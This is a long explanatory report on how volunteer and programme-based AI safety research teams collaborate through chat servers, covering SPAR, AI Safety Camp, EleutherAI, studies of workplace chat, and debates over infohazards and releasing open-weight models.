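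Some features continued almost unchanged, such as a first-layer feature for panic and anxiety that had a close match in each of the next five layers. But when the team required a correlation of at least 0.95 for a match, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Other features became more specialised. One feature responded to "evidence" in many contexts, and a feature two layers later responded mainly to evidence in court.

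The team also found combinations of features that resembled logical operations. A feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two features in the previous layer did, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names such as Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compared this to an AND gate. Their necessity score shows that the Estonia feature depends on both of the others, but not that it fires whenever both are active, as a true AND gate would.

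Two features can be active together without one causing the other. To test for causation, Balcells and colleagues set some features to zero and measured the change in the next layer. More similar pairs had larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, so they advised readers to treat their map of features as mainly showing correlations.

The work was easy to divide. Oesterle designed the system for comparing features in batches and ran the experiments. Balcells built a website for browsing the results, and Ucar searched for groups of related features. Lerner reviewed earlier research, analysed the groups and led the writing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided the compute.

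On 7 November 2024, two months after the round ended, the team posted a summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* (bensenberner, danibalcells and colleagues, 2024), on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In it, the team links to the paper and the website and invites readers to meet them at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The post credits SPAR, but the paper's acknowledgements don't mention it. The post doesn't mention the team's chat or calls, so readers can't tell which service the team used or what its members discussed.

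The paper does mention one method the team tried and dropped. They had first hoped to match features by measuring the angle between their directions, which is much quicker than running millions of tokens through a model. According to an appendix, this might fail because the model may organise its information differently in each layer and because the measure ignores the text the model processes. Balcells and colleagues wrote that early results "were not promising" but gave no figures.

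Two years later, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examined where the same kind of measure fails and cited the SPAR team's paper. The team's early results might have saved the later researchers some work, or they might have been too rough to use. Only someone with access to the team's files or messages could check.

### Finding collaborators in a general server

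The ARENA participant with the research idea posted on several Slack and Discord servers to find collaborators. Alana Xiang saw the messages and suggested running the idea as a SPAR project. SPAR then supplied applicants, and the new mentor chose four.

The mentor at first wanted the team to finish each experiment before starting another. This left people with too little to do, partly because they worked only a few hours a week and had little contact with one another. Once they began working in parallel, they often had to wait for the mentor's decisions. In a second SPAR project, the mentor gave each person a separate piece of work from the start and thought the project was much better managed. This is one mentor's experience, but it suggests that a private channel doesn't make a team talk much if its members have no shared task.

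Several servers are for people who aren't in any programme. *In-person AI safety communities*, an Alignment Ecosystem Development directory that also covers online groups, describes what these servers are for. The table includes BlueDot's workspace for comparison.

| Server | Purpose | Who can join | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | General discussion, with channels for research fields and local groups | No restriction listed | "Thousands" |
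| Alignment Jams, on Discord | Apart Research's regular hackathons | People taking part in the hackathons | None in the directory |
| Rob Miles AI Safety, on Discord | Discussion of AI safety, and work on the website AISafety.info | No restriction listed | None in the directory |
| BlueDot Impact Community, on Slack | Keeping course participants and facilitators in touch | Invited members only | "Hundreds" |

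The AI Alignment Slack is the largest live community of people interested in AI safety, according to *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the directory's home page. Its members answer questions and share opportunities. Volunteers write and develop AISafety.info on the server of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so some of its members share a project without belonging to a cohort. Apart's hackathons also give people something to work on together, but for a much shorter time than a SPAR project.

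The directory's ratings of how active each community is may be generous. It lists the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord as "very active", though the server's organisers have said otherwise. It lists the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, an invite-only workspace for people who build AI safety organisations, as inactive.

Newcomers may not know which private workspaces exist. In *How can I join EA Slack spaces focused on AI governance*, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked whether an active workspace for AI policy existed and how to request access. A public directory helps people find workspaces, but an invite-only group still has to decide whom to admit.

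### Do participants keep working together?

SPAR reports that many mentors and participants continue after the official three months, and that some mentors hire people from their teams, but it doesn't give a percentage. After one online camp, AI Safety Camp wrote that most of its fourteen teams were continuing their work, though it collected the summaries as the camp ended, when plans could still change.

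*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a round with 63 participants and 20 mentors. MATS found that a lack of collaborators was among the obstacles to a career in alignment that fell most during the programme. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an earlier MATS survey, 63% of 72 alumni had found research collaborators through the programme. The summary gets MATS's full name wrong, so the figure needs checking against the survey itself.

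AI Safety Camp's best evidence of lasting connections comes from individual careers and grants. The camp reports that six of its alumni were working at Apollo Research in 2024, including both co-founders. One of them said that research he began at the camp still influenced Apollo's work. The camp also reports that projects started there later received $1.4 million in grants. These are successes the organisers knew about, and teams that broke up quietly would be harder to find.

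Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and tracked participants to estimate that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that the organisers could comment before publication and that Arb's directors had attended the camp. The estimate does not show how many participants kept working with their teammates.

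None of these figures separates the effect of chat from the effects of a mentor, a deadline and an interesting problem. To measure the effect of chat, a programme would need to compare similar teams with and without a shared workspace, or at least ask alumni where they found their later collaborators.

### Is the privacy worth it?

A private channel suits beginners. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says that many participants have never done research before. They can put basic questions to a mentor who chose them and expects to teach them, whereas EleutherAI asks beginners in its public server to mostly observe.

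Privacy also lets a part-time team test an idea before others see it. Someone who works ten hours a week for three months puts in about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. A full-time researcher who saw a promising result in an open channel could easily finish the work first.

People may not need privacy to share half-formed ideas. Phang and colleagues thought EleutherAI's informal public channels made people more willing to guess and to post failures. A shy student might still find it easier to be wrong in front of four teammates than thousands of strangers, but the programmes haven't published a comparison of the two settings.

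Mentors may also find it harder to abandon an idea when a small team has committed to it for three months. The SPAR mentor felt pressure to include everyone's work in the final write-up and avoided changes that would have wasted somebody's effort. The mentor thought this slightly weakened the research but was probably worth it to give participants a good experience.

The main drawback for outsiders is that they have to pass a selection process before they can see the work or join in. AI Safety Camp received 222 applications to join teams in 2024, and 159 people, probably including the project leads, took part in that year's camp. An unsuccessful applicant might have learned a lot just by reading a team's discussion, as Eric Hallahan did at EleutherAI before he began contributing.

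AI Safety Camp partly makes up for this by publishing material before and after each project. In the AI Safety Camp template, project leads describe their first step, their planned output, a backup plan and any way the project could do harm. The camp puts the final plan of every accepted project on its website before the team forms. After the ninth camp, it published summaries, recordings of the final presentations and contact details for every team (*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*). An outsider can therefore compare a team's plan with what it produced, and write to the team about anything that happened in between.

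SPAR's teams present their work at an online Demo Day, and most projects lead to a paper. *Apps now open for Spring 2026* says SPAR also requires regular written reports to ensure teams make progress. A report about a failed experiment could be very useful to outsiders, but only if SPAR or the team publishes it. Publishing these reports matters more as the programme grows. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

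Somebody also has to collect and publish all this material. Two people ran the ninth AI Safety Camp, after a funding shortage forced the organisers to freeze their salaries. Their lowest budget for another camp, $58,000, did not cover continuous support for teams during their projects. AI Safety Camp warned in 2024 that the programme would probably end if its organisers had to move on. The organisers found enough money to continue, and the camp ran again from January to April 2026.

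## What does live chat add to distributed research, and what does it cost?

EleutherAI's members believe working in public chat made their research better. Phang and colleagues say it helps members come across other projects' discussions, admit failures more readily, learn by reading before they contribute, turn ideas into experiments quickly, and pass work between time zones.

The evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from people who took part and stayed, and some of it comes from the same person. Jason Phang praised the server's speed in EleutherAI's 2021 retrospective and again a year later as first author of the paper. Several studies of programmers and office workers provide independent evidence, but none covered AI research.

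### Overhearing other projects

Phang and colleagues thought EleutherAI's members had more chances to collaborate because they saw one another's work in the server's few general channels. The #alphafold channel is a plausible example, but Phang and colleagues didn't count such cases.

Stray and Moe (2020), in *Understanding Coordination in Global Software Engineering*, found a similar benefit at a software company they call Geosoft, where Slack helped members of a project split between Norway and Poland keep track of one another's work. They interviewed 19 people, observed 21 meetings, surveyed 160 employees and read the project's Slack logs. On a project without Slack, a team member complained that "most of the time, we don't know what the developers are doing".

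People can overhear messages only in open channels, though. Stray and Moe had no access to private messages, but several employees estimated that these made up half of the total.

Remote groups may also drift apart. For *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied 61,182 of Microsoft's US employees during the first half of 2020. Microsoft sent its staff home that March, but some had worked from home already. The researchers assumed that any change in the habits of these existing remote workers came from the pandemic or other outside causes, and subtracted it:

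effect of remote work = change among newly remote employees − change among employees who were already remote

The comparison is valid only if the two groups being compared would otherwise have changed in parallel. Under that assumption, remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. Employees also added fewer new collaborators.

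Remote work increased instant messaging at Microsoft, but the extra messaging did not keep the groups connected. EleutherAI's use of public channels might work better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that. Remote work also didn't take corridor conversations away from most of EleutherAI's members, because they had never shared an office.

### Admitting to guesses and failures

In the retrospective, Phang called the server "a replacement for the water cooler conversations" where he could try out his silliest ideas. But he and his co-authors didn't count the failed experiments that members posted or check whether those posts kept anyone from repeating one.

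Some people prefer to ask questions privately. Geosoft's Norwegian managers and senior developers wanted questions in open channels so that others could learn from the answers, but their Polish colleagues kept sending private messages. The Polish developers tended to be less experienced, and fewer of them were used to working in English. They also got faster replies in private. An open channel may feel less casual to a junior member writing in a second language than it does to its regulars.

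Women may be among those missing from chatrooms. In *Exploring the Use of Chatrooms by Developers* (2021), El Mezouar, da Costa and colleagues surveyed 163 developers, nearly all of whom used Slack or Gitter, a chat service with public rooms for open-source projects. Women made up 3.2% of the people who answered an invitation in a chatroom, compared with 13.3% of those who answered an email. The researchers suggested that women may feel less comfortable in chatrooms, but the two methods reached different groups of programmers, so the gap could have another explanation.

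### Reading first and contributing later

Like Eric Hallahan, Charles Foster lurked, reading without posting, before he joined in and worked on projects. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, came to talk about new developments in AI and found that the machine learning engineers needed someone willing to write JavaScript.

These stories show that people can join this way, but not how many do. The retrospective quotes members who stayed. One of them, Horace He, distinguished the many people who offered to help from those who stuck around.

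EleutherAI's server had more than 22,000 members in 2023. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* now reports more than 200 active members a month and more than 150 community researchers. Most people who join the server probably never take part in its research, though the figures come from different years and EleutherAI doesn't define "active".

Some independent evidence suggests that people who ask for help also give it. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 1.4 million messages from the main rooms of eight open-source communities. In the room for Deeplearning4j, a library for building neural networks, 37% of participants had both started conversations and replied in other people's, compared with only 13% in the room for Ethereum, a blockchain system. The study doesn't show which they did first.

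EleutherAI now supplements silent reading with its Summer of Open AI Research, which gives people with little experience five weeks of research under a mentor.

### From idea to experiment

Phang wrote that members could turn an idea from a new paper into a full experiment very quickly. The server even had a #speedrun channel. He and his co-authors later argued that this speed also improved discussion, because people took it more seriously when they knew it might soon lead to an experiment.

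Work could start quickly, as when RiversHaveWings adapted OpenAI's image models within six days. But a fast start didn't guarantee a fast release, and the first GPT-Neo models sat in storage for months after training. Phang and colleagues give no typical time from suggestion to first result.

Other researchers have measured a smaller part of the process, which is how long people wait for a reply.

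| | Shi and colleagues | El Mezouar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations timed | 173,278, from eight Gitter rooms | 200, from one room |
| How they separated the conversations | With a program | By hand |
| Typical wait | 220 seconds for a first reply (average) | Almost 13 minutes for a first solution (median) |
| Faster than Stack Overflow? | Yes | Not clearly |

Shi and colleagues concluded that chat was 50% faster than fast answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But they compared the average wait in chat with 439 seconds, the longest wait that an earlier study had counted as fast, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

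El Mezouar and colleagues found that 61.9% of chat conversations got a response within an hour, compared with 69.2% of answered questions on Stack Overflow. The second figure leaves out questions that nobody answered, so it overstates how often people who ask on Stack Overflow get a response within an hour. Questions in chat also go unanswered. Shi and colleagues examined 749 conversations by hand and found that 24% had no reply.

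A larger server may not bring much faster replies. El Mezouar and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.17) between the number of people in a room and how quickly they responded.

The Gitter questions also differed from those in a research server. About 29% of the conversations that Shi and colleagues examined were about how to use a project's programming functions, which somebody in the room may already know. In the invented example, nobody knew why Ana's graph had plunged, so Wen had to repeat a training run to find out. People can find an expert quickly through chat, but when the answer depends on a week-long run, they still have to wait for it to finish.

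### Passing work between time zones

The Gitter rooms were quietest between 01:00 and 06:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Beijing, so people working in China had the fewest people to ask for help during much of their day. The rooms were also quieter at weekends, when volunteers with ordinary jobs are more likely to be free.

Shi and colleagues can't show how well people pick up work overnight. The longest wait for a reply in their data was 21 minutes, so their program probably failed to match later replies to their questions. It would have missed Jonas's reply to Ana, which came after nine hours.

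Geosoft had a project whose members in China, Norway and the United States shared no working hours and could not hold a joint meeting. That project would have been a good test of chat across time zones, but Stray and Moe analysed Slack logs from the project in Norway and Poland, which had no time difference. The main evidence for EleutherAI's claim is still its members' experience.

### Crowded channels and interruptions

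Crowded channels help people overhear a project, but they can also make it hard to follow. Six doctoral students, with help from a senior researcher, had to separate the messages by hand before Shi and colleagues could examine the 749 conversations. The students mostly agreed with one another. The researchers then tried four programs on the same task, and the best scored between 0.47 and 0.81 on four measures where 1 is perfect. A newcomer reading EleutherAI's old discussions has to do the same sorting, usually alone.

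Geosoft's Norwegian and Polish developers used Slack for more than a year before they agreed on rules for it. They decided to open a separate channel for each new feature or bug, announce it in the general channel and archive it when the work was finished. But they worried about having too many channels to follow. Moving a project into its own channel also means fewer people will come across it by accident.

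Automatic messages can drive people out of a channel. *A Case Study on Tool Support for Collaboration in Agile Development* (2020) describes a company where Jenkins, a program that builds and tests code, posted so many notices in #core that people could no longer talk there. One developer reported a bug by email instead. An AI team could have the same problem if a bot announced every change to its code.

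Developers disagree about whether chat makes them more productive. In El Mezouar and colleagues' survey, 40.5% said it helped, 15.9% said it hurt, and 37.5% reported mixed effects or none. One respondent blamed the fear of missing out, and another said that something was always going on in the chat. These results are self-reported, most respondents came from large, active rooms, and anyone who had given up on chat would have been less likely to see the survey.

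*Why Developers Are Slacking Off* (Lin, Zagalsky and colleagues, 2016) reports 104 responses to two surveys about the uses and benefits of Slack. Communication was by far the most common use, with 75 mentions, compared with 20 for taking part in communities of people with shared interests. One developer said that losing Slack would be "just like turning our lights off". But the researchers had recruited people who already used Slack or had shown an interest in building bots for it. The results help explain why people like Slack, but they don't show whether a team works better with it.

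### Who gets heard

At Geosoft, 10 of the 30 most active people wrote 86% of the messages in the channels that Stray and Moe analysed. Two of the top three were Norwegian technical leads. Part of their job was to help less experienced developers, so some of this imbalance was useful. The Polish developers also sent many private messages, which the count left out.

People who post often can still gain influence that has little to do with the quality of their arguments. One developer in El Mezouar and colleagues' study said that "louder voices tend to win", and another admitted that people who pressed him on Slack for a fix would probably get one sooner.

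The same could happen when a research group chooses its next experiment. Suppose two people propose tests in the morning, and one stays online all day to answer objections while the other goes to work. By evening, the group may have started the online person's test simply because that person was there to defend it. Apache's 72-hour votes are meant to prevent this.

### When volunteers and organisers leave

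Phang and colleagues counted the difficulty of keeping volunteers among the main drawbacks of their approach, but they gave no dropout rate.

Geosoft's employees used an #out-of-office channel to say when they were ill or running late. But a volunteer who loses interest may just stop posting, leaving the others to decide whether to wait, offer help or reassign the task. This is especially awkward if the missing person was cleaning data that everyone else needs.

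Chat may not be the reason volunteers leave. They can leave a project that uses email just as easily, and EleutherAI's volunteers were doing research on top of jobs and degrees. The group later helped some contributors find funding to work part-time, which addresses the shortage of time more directly than a better chat program would.

Losing an organiser can do more damage. Shi and colleagues mapped each Gitter community by connecting the person who started a conversation with everyone who replied. Three of the eight communities depended on a single central person, four had several, and one had no obvious centre. The researchers warned that the three with a single central person were most at risk if that person became inactive, but they inferred this from the maps and didn't observe a community fail.

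EleutherAI's quiet period in 2022 is closer to direct evidence, because it came after several leaders had taken other jobs.

### Chatbots and AI-written messages

EleutherAI had AI-generated posts in its server by 2021, and its members enjoyed them. They had created the channel #the-faraday-cage so that anyone could try the early GPT-Neo models, mostly to laugh at how bad they were. A member, BoneAmputee, then added BATbot McHorse, a bot that used some of the group's idle GPUs to draw pictures from written descriptions. It had made more than 35,000 pictures by July 2021. People knew they were looking at a bot's work, and most of it stayed in one channel.

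The official Discord server for VRChat, a virtual reality platform, also had a separate channel for its AI helper. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) compares messages from this channel with messages from one where members helped each other. Over about ten months, members started 8,482 threads in the human channel and 2,905 in the AI channel, which opened four weeks later. The AI helper could answer written questions but couldn't make much use of images, and it socialised much less than human helpers did.

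A Discord community for gay gamers voted to set a similar limit by keeping Anthropic's Claude in its own channel, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic executive and one of the server's moderators, overrode the vote. Members who spoke anonymously said the server was now largely deserted, and blamed both the chatbot and Clinton's behaviour.

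AI-written messages passed off as human are a different problem, because moderators have to find them first. In July 2025, Simon Willison quoted Aphyr, who helps run a Mastodon server and suspected that a spam campaign was using a language model to write plausible account applications. Rejecting a real person's application by mistake could cut them off from a small community, and Aphyr wrote, "I do not have the time or emotional energy" to keep screening applications. Checking newcomers to an open research server could also keep out real contributors. EleutherAI found people like Laurence Golding because its server was easy to join.

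Several software communities have responded with written rules:

- Zulip, an open-source chat service, bans AI-generated messages in its community but allows AI help with spelling, grammar and translation.
- Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans all of these uses in the programming language project's official chat, including AI translation.
- Grafana, a software company, allows AI-generated answers in its forum and Slack if the person posting them has read and verified them.
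- Libera.Chat allows AI bots on its IRC network, but their operators need permission to run them in other people's channels and should make sure that users know about them.

The forum LessWrong once had a policy that AI agents able to post by themselves had to work with a human in nearly all cases.

Research servers have published much less about this problem. Grafana's rule would suit them fairly well, because it also forbids people to present AI text as their own experience. If someone in a research channel reports that a new setting made training more stable, others may use shared compute to test it. They need to know that the person ran the experiment, whether or not an AI model helped write the message. A ban as strict as Zig's would exclude some people who use AI to write in English, and language was already a barrier at Geosoft.

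### A fair test of chat

None of these studies compared research projects run by chat with similar projects run by other means. EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin used different tools, but they also differed in compute, staff size and type of project. If one of them published sooner or kept more volunteers, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from chat.

Yang and colleagues' method suggests one way to find out. If a group moved half of its projects from Discord to public GitHub discussions on a set date and left the rest on Discord, researchers could compare how the two sets changed, as long as the group didn't choose the most promising projects to move. A training programme with more than a hundred projects could go further and assign the tools at random.

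To measure how live chat affects distributed research, researchers would need to record how long each team took to get a first result, how many volunteers finished what they had promised, how many errors outsiders caught, and who had a say in decisions. They would also have to follow abandoned projects, since these seldom produce a paper.

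## What should not be discussed in an open server?

A research group can review a model or a paper before releasing it, but anyone reading an open channel can copy a message before a moderator notices it. Suppose a member studying how networks learn finds that a small change makes training twice as fast. The discovery would help safety researchers with little compute, but also a company racing to build a more powerful model. Researchers call such work dual-use because people can use it for good or harm.

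Phang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that EleutherAI had no real solution to this problem. The group thought carefully before releasing a major model but could not "apply similar scrutiny to all discussion", so it relied on community norms. Because its few private channels were for administration and moderation, a member with a worrying result had no obvious place to raise it privately.

The norms may sometimes have worked. After starting Conjecture, Leahy said that EleutherAI had discovered at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The group later published it. If he is right, members who were worried about a discovery could keep it secret even on a server that was public by default, though another of the server's thousands of members might have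 posted the same idea at once.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

EleutherAI explained its position on models in much more detail, mainly in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a blog post from when the group was still trying to replicate GPT-3.

EleutherAI's first argument for sharing large models was that some safety research requires the model itself. Customers of a commercial service can send a model text and read the reply, but they can't examine its weights. Some abilities also appear only in large models. EleutherAI thought that the first truly dangerous AI might be a larger version of the same design, so it wanted researchers to study the design while it was still fairly harmless. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, which the group took as evidence that models of that size were safe enough to share.

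The second argument was that other people would build such models anyway. EleutherAI thought OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method worked if the developer spent enough money. The group listed six similar projects and noted that even volunteers with donated compute could attempt one. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from that 1%.

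EleutherAI also rejected the idea that withholding models would protect the public from disinformation. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society needed to study such attacks and develop defences. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman gave a broader reason for the group's work, saying that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on such models' capabilities, limitations and biases.

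The group did set a limit by refusing to release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. But that is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and even the model that Marin began training in August 2026 is only about three times that size, so the limit gives no guidance on models in between.

EleutherAI correctly predicted that others would build these models, including BLOOM. But it now counts BLOOM among the projects its own members helped start or build, so the group contributed to the outcome it had predicted.

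The comparison with volunteers is less convincing, because EleutherAI's volunteers had hardware from Google and CoreWeave that an ordinary criminal would not have. Once the volunteers published the weights, however, a criminal no longer needed that hardware to get the model.

Safety researchers did use EleutherAI's models. Cunningham's team, for example, used Pythia for its work on sparse autoencoders. But the team mostly studied a 70-million-parameter model, so its success is better evidence for releasing small models than the largest ones.

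### The case against open replication and open talk

Critics in AI safety worry that researchers will learn to build very powerful AI before they learn to control it. Anything that helps researchers build it sooner leaves less time to work on control. An open copy of a company's model gives everyone working code and weights, and the publicity may encourage more people to compete to build powerful AI.

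Nobody can recall the copies, either. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, Aguirre (2025) applied this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that can do most tasks as well as a human expert. He argued that any guardrails would be "as good as gone" once developers released such a system widely. EleutherAI's researchers accept part of this argument. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests, could plausibly work only while people used the model through a service its developer monitored.

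EleutherAI's argument for releasing models is also a poor defence of open technical discussion. OpenAI had already described GPT-3 in public, so the volunteers were copying something the whole field knew about. But someone who posts a new training method in a channel may be sharing something other researchers have not thought of yet. Even if they would have found it eventually, it is uncertain how long they would have taken.

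EleutherAI's members reasonably replied that they were far behind the leading companies. Those companies could learn little from EleutherAI's models, but outside researchers could study them. Leahy said people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already understood why GPT-3 mattered. He also thought the server had made alignment respectable among machine learning researchers. By his count, five core members changed jobs because of EleutherAI, and four of them went into alignment.

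The critics' best reply is that when researchers are unsure whether an idea is dangerous, a short delay is usually safer, because they can still publish the idea later but can't take it back once it's posted. This is a strong argument for holding back a rare, striking result. It is much weaker for everyday discussion, because members would stop using a channel if every graph had to wait for approval.

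People also disagree about which ideas are dangerous. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers keep quiet about anything their colleagues consider hazardous, even if they disagree. Otherwise, whoever fails to see that an idea is dangerous will spread it. But in a large server, this rule would let one anxious member stop discussion of a subject, and nobody could follow it without first learning what everyone else was worried about.

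### Conjecture's rules for sensitive information

Leahy and Black left EleutherAI to run Conjecture, which made caution the default. An infohazard is information that can cause harm if it spreads, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to information that could bring AGI sooner, such as code for training networks faster. Employees were not even supposed to reveal that the company was interested in certain published techniques, since this might draw attention to the techniques.

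The company justified the policy with a short calculation. If each person keeps every secret with probability p, and people act independently, the chance that a group of n people leaks nothing is:

chance of no leak = pⁿ

If each person in a group of 30 independently has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. For 1,000 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance is about one in 23,000. Asking everyone to be careful therefore can't keep a secret safe in an open server.

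Conjecture divided its projects into three levels:

| Level | Who could know | What it took to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific people on a written list | Agreement from everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
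| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but employees still had to use discretion |

Leahy, the coordinator, had access to every secret. Anyone could ask to start a secret project, and he was expected to agree unless he had a good reason not to. To add someone to a secret project, a member first spoke to the project's leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy could veto the addition even if they all agreed. Employees could say they worked on secret projects, but nothing more. They signed nondisclosure agreements, and the company would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose.

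The policy also told employees to discuss secret and private projects aloud where possible and avoid leaving a written record. EleutherAI, by contrast, held nearly all its discussions in text so that newcomers could read them. Conjecture classed EleutherAI's public channels as public outlets, along with LessWrong, and assumed that anything posted there would be permanently public.

According to EleutherAI, Leahy's company, Conjecture, still tested its tools and products in public on a Discord server called Lemma, and Leahy invited EleutherAI's members there when he stepped down from the group.

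Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, as posted on GreaterWrong, gives the example of someone on a public project who realises that a proposed experiment might make models more capable. Under the policy, they should speak privately to the project's leader or the coordinator, who can set up a secret project to investigate. If the experiment turns out to be safe, the team can bring it back into the public project.

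Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can keep researchers from improving each other's ideas and lead them to duplicate work. It could also make employees lonely, since most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues. The company considered giving people on secret projects a confidant who would know the work only in outline.

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried that decisions would be slow because they needed so many people's consent, and that outside reviewers could take months. The commenter also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss all the secrets with, and suggested letting a second person know everything and having the coordinator give same-day answers to questions about sharing private projects. Another reader wanted an update after six months, but realised that Conjecture might not be able to write one without leaking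 something.

According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June 2023, Conjecture said that many other organisations had expressed support for its policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one.

An open server couldn't adopt all of Conjecture's policy. Conjecture chose its employees and could fire them, but a server that admits thousands of people under pseudonyms can at most ban someone after a leak. The server could still copy the procedure for moving a single worrying experiment out of public view.

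### Keeping only the sensitive work private

The simplest way to keep a topic out of the open channels is to discuss it in a private channel with the few people who need to know. LAION's researchers had a private server, though they used it for unfinished work. Discord's permissions make a private channel easy to create, but somebody has to keep track of who can read it, and people who join later can normally read the old messages.

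Members also need to know whom to ask, before they post, if they are unsure whether something is safe to share. A server could name a trusted moderator to answer these questions privately. This would especially help newcomers, who may not recognise a dangerous result or may be too embarrassed to risk a false alarm.

A written rule could then cover a short list of subjects. It might ask members not to post instructions for making biological weapons or details of unfixed security holes, and to check with a moderator before sharing a large improvement in training. There is a precedent in Apache, which discusses security problems on private mailing lists.

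Moderators could hide a doubtful message before discussing it with its author, but readers may already have copied it, and a conspicuous deletion can attract more attention than the message did. Conjecture warned its employees about this risk when they made public information secret.

Deleting messages will matter more as chat becomes easier to search. If members posted dangerous biological details in a channel that search engines could index, a model with a search tool could use them. That would weaken safeguards like the one O'Brien and colleagues built by filtering training data.

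Developers can release finished models in stages, publishing a less powerful version first and deciding later whether to publish the rest. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how large a scale it had in mind. Leahy, who was then building his own copy of GPT-2, reportedly decided not to release it after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him releasing it would set a bad precedent.

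*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends assessing each model's risks to decide how widely to release it. A team with an open server could do this without closing its channels, since members can discuss a training run in public while the team keeps the weights private.

### The dispute in 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, compares open models to the open-source software that now runs much of the internet. Several of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The article's case for open weights is that they are the only way for people to truly own the AI they use, and its case against them is that nobody can then stop criminals from using it.

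Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026) and published a response three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company did not want to ban open-weight models as a category, but he doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. He wanted developers to test for such risks before release. Developers can hold back weights until they finish testing, but a chat message is published as soon as someone sends it.

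Others want the law to treat open and closed models alike. Zvi argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that a safety law could not let people publish any model they liked just because it was open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treated the risks of open models as a research problem. Its co-authors included people from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

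EleutherAI still says that a handful of companies should not control decisions about AI, and it still works mainly in its public Discord server. But much of its safety research now concerns protections that keep working after someone downloads and retrains a model. It also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation.

Leahy has moved further from the position he helped make famous. Soon after starting Conjecture, he said releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three years later, he announced Conjecture was winding down and became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

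## Why is research done in chat hard to find and keep?

A researcher looking for an old experiment in a chat server can't count on finding it. The original message may be behind a login, or Slack may have deleted it. Even if it is still in the channel, it may make little sense without the messages around it. Conjecture told its staff to assume that anything they posted in a public channel would be public forever. That is sensible for secrets, since any reader may have saved a copy, but a researcher may not be able to find that copy.

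### What "searchable" means on Discord

Phang and colleagues were comparing text with video calls when they described almost all of EleutherAI's discussion as "publicly accessible and searchable". The claim is true for members, who can search Discord for "learning rate" and find messages from 2020.

Search engines don't find messages on Discord, because the program they use to open pages and follow links has no Discord account. Members can search a server, but they already know it exists and have joined it. A researcher who has never heard that EleutherAI discussed a problem has no reason to look on its server.

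An author can cite a link to a Discord message in a paper, but a reader who isn't a member of the server can't open it. When it mattered who had found something first, EleutherAI used other records. Phang and colleagues report that the group cited its own tweets and wrote blog posts to correct the public record, and that this was not always enough.

Discord's new web pages for Discoverable Servers leave out older conversations, so they won't make it any easier to find the messages in which EleutherAI's volunteers debugged GPT-Neo or planned GPT-NeoX-20B.

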